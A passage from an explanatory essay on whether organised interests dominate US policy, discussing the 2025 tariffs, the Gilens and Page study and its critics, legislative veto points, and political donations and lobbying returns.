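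Steel companies welcomed the tariffs on steel, and the United Auto Workers union welcomed those on cars. But the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Retail Federation, two of the largest business lobbies in the country, objected to the broad tariffs, as did many manufacturers that rely on imported parts.

*Protection for Sale* doesn't explain such a broad increase well. In the earlier numerical example, the average tariff would rise from 2.0% to 19.5% only if *a* fell from about 46 to about 5, and no obvious change in lobbying would explain so large a fall. The government also taxed goods such as coffee, which the country hardly produces. For these goods *z* is close to zero, so a lobby would have almost nothing to gain from a tariff.

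Pujolas and Rossbach inferred the government's aims from its tariffs. The pattern implies a growing interest in revenue and a willingness to accept losses at home to hurt China. Revenue can't explain all the tariffs, because a fifth of the rates were so high that lowering them would have brought in more money.

Voters' support for tariffs explains the start of this episode better than what followed. Donald Trump won the 2024 election after campaigning on a tariff on all imports and a higher one on Chinese goods. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, a small majority of registered voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate with such a plan. Once the tariffs were in place, about six in ten Americans disapproved of them in Pew Research Center surveys in both April and August 2025, though most Republicans still approved.

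So the majority lost to a president with strong views on trade, backed by a large minority of the public, rather than to a small group of producers. Trade was one of many issues in the election, and people who disliked the tariffs may have voted for him because of immigration or inflation. He also relied largely on powers that Congress had given to presidents, so he didn't have to win a vote on each tariff.

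Organised interests had more visible success in getting exemptions. In April 2025, within days of announcing tariffs on nearly every country, the US government exempted smartphones and computers, which a few very large companies import. Ordinary buyers got some relief in November, when the government exempted coffee, bananas and beef after months of complaints about food prices. Few American growers compete with imported coffee or bananas, but cattle ranchers compete with imported beef, so the beef exemption was a win for consumers over producers.

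Importers also went to court, including a maker of educational toys and a wine company. In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of the tariffs didn't authorise them. As Oliver and Marwell's argument about group size would suggest, a few people with enough at stake to sue can win something for millions who never contributed. But on the same day, the president announced a new worldwide tariff under a different law.

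## How often does policy follow organised interests rather than the public?

Sugar growers are famous because they have done so well, so we can't use their case to estimate how often organised interests get their way. For that we need a large set of proposals chosen without regard to their outcomes. The best-known studies of this kind compare what the federal government did with what people told pollsters they wanted. Because polls count everyone equally, however much they have at stake, these studies can show that policy departed from majority opinion but not whether the winners had less at stake in total.

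### What happened to 1,779 proposals

Gilens and Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each of which asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in federal policy. Gilens and his assistants then checked whether the government made the change within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution, whom they call average citizens, and among people at the 90th percentile, who stand in for the rich. Household income at the 90th percentile was about $146,000 in 2012 dollars.

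They also recorded where 43 powerful interest groups and industries stood. A group strongly on one side counts as 1 and a group somewhat on that side as ½. If these add up to P in favour and O against, the groups' net position is

ln(P + 1) − ln(O + 1).

The logarithms make each extra group count for less. A second strong supporter adds 0.41, while an eleventh adds only 0.09.

The table shows how strongly each set of views predicted a change in policy, first alone and then with the other two taken into account.

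| Whose views | Alone | With the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens seem to influence policy, but their estimated effect almost disappears once the analysis accounts for the preferences of the affluent. A proposal has about a 30% chance of adoption whether few or most average citizens support it. The chance of adoption rises from 18% to 45% as support among the affluent rises from one in five to four in five, and from 16% to 47% as interest groups move from strong opposition to strong support.

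Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence on policy, and several journalists wrote that the United States was an oligarchy. The study's estimate for interest groups is more relevant to special-interest domination than its estimate for the affluent, who are not a concentrated interest. The affluent make up a large part of the population, and a person with an income of $146,000 a year doesn't obviously have more at stake in a rule on school prayer than a person with half that.

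### Business groups and mass-membership groups

When Gilens and Page separated the interest groups, business groups had an estimated effect of 0.43, and mass-membership groups, such as unions and the retirees' association AARP, had an estimated effect of 0.24. Business groups had the larger effect because about twice as many of them took part in the average issue, not because each group was more persuasive. That is what one would expect if free riding keeps many large groups from organising.

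Business groups' positions had almost no relationship to average citizens' views (a correlation of −0.10), so these groups were not fighting the public most of the time. Drug companies want more health spending and defence contractors want more weapons, and the public sometimes agrees. Mass-membership groups represented the public only slightly better, with a correlation of 0.12. Unions and AARP tended to side with average citizens, but gun owners' groups tended to oppose them.

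The choice of proposals probably makes interest groups look weaker than they are. Pollsters ask about policies that many people have heard of, and rarely about a tax break for two companies. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, whom Gilens and Page cite, thought business groups did best when a conflict was narrow and out of public view. If he was right, the 1,779 proposals leave out most of the decisions where domination is most likely.

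### Who wins when the middle and the affluent disagree?

Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (*When do the Rich Win?*, 2017) reanalysed the same data and found that majorities of both groups took the same side on 89.6% of the proposals and disagreed on the other 185.

| | Middle in favour, affluent opposed | Affluent in favour, middle opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 78 | 107 |
| Adopted | 20 (26%) | 40 (37%) |

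A group also wins when a proposal it opposes fails. Counting both kinds of victory, the middle won 87 disputes (47%) and the affluent won 98 (53%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The affluent also prevailed on some policies that didn't lean right, such as the approval of the abortion pill RU-486, which a majority of the middle opposed.

The affluent did somewhat better than the even split suggests, because most proposals fail and the middle more often wanted no change. If the government had ignored both groups and adopted 32% of the proposals each group favoured, the middle would have won about 98 disputes and the affluent about 87. The actual result was almost exactly the reverse, so the affluent won about 11 more disputes over 22 years than they would have if the government had ignored both groups.

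The poor did worse. When only people at the tenth income percentile favoured a change, it passed 19% of the time, compared with 24% when no group favoured it. That gap may be due to chance, but there is no sign that support from the poor alone helped.

Gilens and Page accept that average citizens often get what they want. Their claim is about influence, and they use the term "democracy by coincidence" for cases where people with no influence get what they want because someone powerful happens to agree with them. The distinction is fair, and data on how often citizens get their way can't refute the claim.

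In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), Enns argued that the preferences of middle-income and affluent people coincide more than Gilens and Page allowed. In one of his examples, 72% of middle-income people and 60% of the affluent want more money for schools, while 52% of middle-income people and 40% of the affluent want a higher minimum wage. The groups are 12 points apart on both questions, but a politician who listened to either one would start with schools. Even among proposals where the groups differed by more than ten points, their levels of support correlated at 0.68.

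Gilens (2015) pointed out in his reply, *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, that he had long distinguished influence from agreement himself. He also denied that coincidence was common enough to satisfy the middle class, since the affluent were twice as likely to see the policies they strongly favoured adopted. Enns answered that this gap came from about 5% of the data. Had the middle class fared as well as the affluent on those proposals, about 20 outcomes would have changed in more than two decades.

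### Can the data tell the two groups apart?

Views that move together are hard to separate statistically. The raw correlation between the views of middle-income and affluent people was 0.94. Gilens and Page attributed part of this to polling errors that affect both groups alike, such as those caused by a slanted question, and their correction lowered it to 0.78.

In *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, Bashir (2015) simulated a world in which average citizens had a substantial effect on policy, about 0.4, and reported that the method wrongly put it near zero more than 20% of the time. Gilens reran the simulation and found that Bashir's version had discarded about 95% of the artificial data sets, keeping those in which average citizens looked unusually weak. Without that filter, and without another step that shrank all the effects, the method went wrong less than 1% of the time. Gilens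 seems to be right on this point.

Bashir's simpler observation has held up better. All three sets of views together explain only 7.4% of the variation in what the government did. This weak fit doesn't make the estimated effects wrong, since wars, recessions and elections also change policy, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that any group in the study controlled policy. When neither the middle nor the affluent wanted a change, it still happened 23% of the time.

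Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, makes a more damaging criticism by showing that a method Gilens used in earlier work can hide influence. Gilens looked only at proposals where income groups differed by more than ten points, which seems the obvious way to find out whom politicians follow. The cause is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern present in each part of the data vanishes when the parts are combined. Here is an invented example.

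| Who likes the proposals more | Support among the poor | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 20% | 35% |
| The affluent | 40% | 45% |
| The poor | 60% | 30% |
| The poor | 80% | 40% |

Within each pair, when support among the poor is 20 points higher, adoption is 10 points higher. But a line fitted through all four rows is flat, so a researcher relying on it would conclude that policy does not respond to what the poor want.

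The criticism doesn't change the fact that proposals the affluent like more still pass more often, both in Gilens's data and in the example table. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* (2026), a blog exchange with Enns, Andrew Gelman says this sounds close to what people took from the original research. Enns replies that politicians don't have the polling to work out which group likes a proposal more, so something else must explain the pattern. Nobody has yet shown what that is. The affluent could have an advantage that works through some other channel, or they could simply tend to like the kinds of proposals that pass for other reasons.

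Enns also finds that the estimates in *Testing Theories of American Politics* depend heavily on the size of the correction for shared polling error, which nobody can know exactly. He concludes that the data can't separate the effects of different income groups. The data do allow a comparison between the public as a whole and interest groups, whose positions are only weakly related to public opinion. In that comparison, the public has an estimated effect of 3.11, business groups 2.37 and mass-membership groups 1.11, though the gap between the public and business could be due to chance. These figures come from a different kind of model, so they aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

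The two sides disagree about whether average citizens influence policy, but both find that business groups do, even after accounting for what the public wants. The finding about business groups is more useful for studying special interests, and it has held up so far.

### Other countries and other explanations

Researchers who copied Gilens's method found similar patterns in Norway and the Netherlands, where private money plays a much smaller part in campaigns. If those results are right, donations can't fully explain why policy follows the affluent. Enns would say that the method produced the same mistake in each country. He also lists studies, including Elkjær and Iversen's, in which policy sometimes matches the views of middle-income or even low-income people more closely than those of the affluent.

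Party may explain some of the apparent influence of income. Lax, Phillips and Zelizer (2019), in *The Party or the Purse?*, examined 49 Senate votes between 2001 and 2015. They accounted for senators' partisan bias as well as the influence of money, and found that earlier work had overstated the influence of the affluent. *Race, Responsiveness, and Representation in U.S. Lawmaking* (Markarian, Hacker and colleagues, 2025) also compared racial groups. Different groups get their way under Democrats and Republicans, as Markarian explains in the Niskanen Center's *Which groups win policy under each party?* A study that pools two decades can miss this, because a group that wins under one president and loses under the next will appear to have had average success throughout.

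### Why it is easier to block than to change

Even very popular policy changes usually fail in the United States. Gilens and Page found that when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. Bashir calculates that proposals with at least 80% support among the affluent passed only 52% of the time.

A bill has to pass several stages, and its opponents need to block it at only one. Suppose there are five stages (a committee vote and a floor vote in each chamber, then the president's signature) and a bill has an 80% chance of passing each. It then has a 33% chance of becoming law. A lobby that supports the bill and guarantees its passage at one stage raises this to 41%, while a lobby that opposes it and cuts its chance at one stage to 40% lowers this to 16%.

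Organised groups oppose policy change more often than they support it. Of the 1,357 proposals on which at least one group took a position, most groups opposed change in 55% of cases and favoured it in 36%. When groups are evenly balanced, a proposal fails about 70% of the time. Strong opposition raises that to 84%, while strong support raises the chance of passing from about 30% to 47%. Opponents win far more often than supporters, but this overstates their influence, because both kinds of lobbying change a proposal's chances by about the same amount.

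For their 2009 book *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed lobbying on 98 issues in Washington and measured each side's resources, including campaign contributions, lobbying budgets and members. The side with more resources did only somewhat better, and on most of the issues policy had not changed after four years. Wealthy groups often faced wealthy opponents, and one side of an issue could include both a rich corporation and a poor charity.

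This doesn't prove that wealthy groups are weak, because existing policy already reflects the results of earlier fights, as Baumgartner and his colleagues point out. A group that won a tax break in 1980 doesn't need to win anything now. It would appear in a study like theirs only if someone tried to take the tax break away. If nobody thinks that worth trying, the data won't show the group's power.

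The same obstacles also protect the public from new favours. A hundred dairy farmers who want a price support have to get it through every stage, while the milk drinkers' allies need to stop it only once. The obstacles help whichever side current law favours. The ten companies that oppose the clean-air rule are in the best position because they want no change. Sugar growers are in a weaker position because their programme needs renewing from time to time.

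### Why is there so little money in politics?

If political contributions buy policy, the price is very low, a puzzle Gordon Tullock raised in 1972. In a typical example, a farm bill provided about $6,000 in subsidies for every dollar of contributions. Any company offered that return should give more, and its rivals should bid against it until the return fell to an ordinary level.

In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder found that legal limits did not explain why campaign contributions were so low. A political action committee, through which a company or union gives to campaigns, could give a candidate $10,000 per election cycle, but the average contribution was about $1,700. Many of the largest companies had no such committee. Most campaign money came from individuals, usually in small amounts.

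They concluded that contributions buy very little. They reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress, and in roughly three of every four tests the money had no statistically significant effect or an effect in the wrong direction. Legislators' own beliefs, their party and their voters explained far more. The researchers argued that people give for much the same reason that they join a cause or go to a rally, because they enjoy taking part.

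This fits individual donors better than companies, since companies don't go to rallies. It also rests mostly on recorded votes, where legislators are most exposed. A contribution might instead buy a sentence in a committee draft, which gets no recorded vote. A promise or threat to spend money can also work without being carried out, as in Dal Bó's model, where a buyer never has to pay the largest sums it promises.

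Later research has looked more at lobbying, on which organised groups spend several times as much as their committees give to candidates. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz studied companies that lobbied for a tax holiday on foreign profits in 2004 and calculated a gain of $220 for every dollar spent. But that figure comes from a campaign that succeeded. If a $1 million campaign raises the chance of a $500 million subsidy by half a percentage point, its expected gain is $2.5 million, or $2.50 per dollar, although the lobby will seem to have made $500 per dollar if the subsidy passes.

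Karam Kang's 2016 study of energy legislation supports this explanation. Kang estimated that lobbying changed a policy's chance of enactment only very slightly, but that the policies were worth so much to the companies that the average return was still above 130%. Tullock's puzzle is mostly resolved if a dollar buys a small chance of a very valuable policy, and free riding explains some of what remains.

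A small change in the odds is enough for domination to occur now and then. It isn't enough for a lobby to count on.

### What a donation buys

Political donations seem to help people get meetings with members of Congress and their senior staff. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested this in a study published in 2016, working with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The organisation told randomly chosen offices that these people were donors and told the rest only that they were constituents. Of the offices that knew about the donations, 12.5% offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4% of the others.

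The people were the same kind in both cases, so the difference must come from what the offices believed about them. But the number of such meetings was small, and the offices all belonged to one party. The experiment also tested only access to legislators, not whether anyone changed a vote after talking to a donor. A legislator may listen to a donor and then do what the party wants.

Still, access is more useful to a company that knows which clause of the clean-air rule to change than to a member of the public with $10 at stake.

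Very rich donors may influence how politicians vote, as well as get meetings with them. *Concentration of Campaign Contributions and the Impact of Wealth on the Political Process* reports that the share of contributions from wealthy individuals in the United States has grown nearly fivefold. It also finds that politicians who receive more of this money vote more often in line with the interests of the wealthy, and argues that the money is the cause. The survey data above cannot test this, because a household at the 90th percentile has much more in common with an average household than with a billionaire's.

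### One industry's money in an election

Fairshake, a campaign group funded mainly by a few cryptocurrency companies and investors, spent well over $100 million together with its affiliates on congressional races in 2024. Its advertisements seldom mentioned cryptocurrency. About nine in ten of the candidates it backed won.

That record is weak evidence of the money's effect. Well over nine in ten House incumbents win re-election in a normal year, so a group that backs mostly incumbents and favourites from both parties can match that record without changing any result.

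The Ohio race frightened other politicians. The cryptocurrency industry spent about $40 million there to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, a Democrat and a critic of cryptocurrency, and he lost by about 206,000 votes. At $400 a vote, the upper figure from Bombardini and Trebbi's work, $40 million would persuade 100,000 people. If all of them switched from Brown to his opponent, the margin would shift by 200,000 votes, so the money could just about have decided the race. But Donald Trump carried Ohio by 11 points on the same day, and Brown might have lost anyway.

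The industry may have gained either way. In July 2025 Congress passed a law the industry had wanted on stablecoins, a kind of cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. Many Democrats voted for it, some perhaps because of Ohio and others perhaps because they liked the bill. The new president had also campaigned in support of the industry.

Investors and executives in artificial intelligence copied the approach for the 2026 elections. Their group, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the opposing side of the debate over regulation. Counting victories is even less informative here because the industry's money went to both sides, and each group's spending may have cancelled some of the other's.
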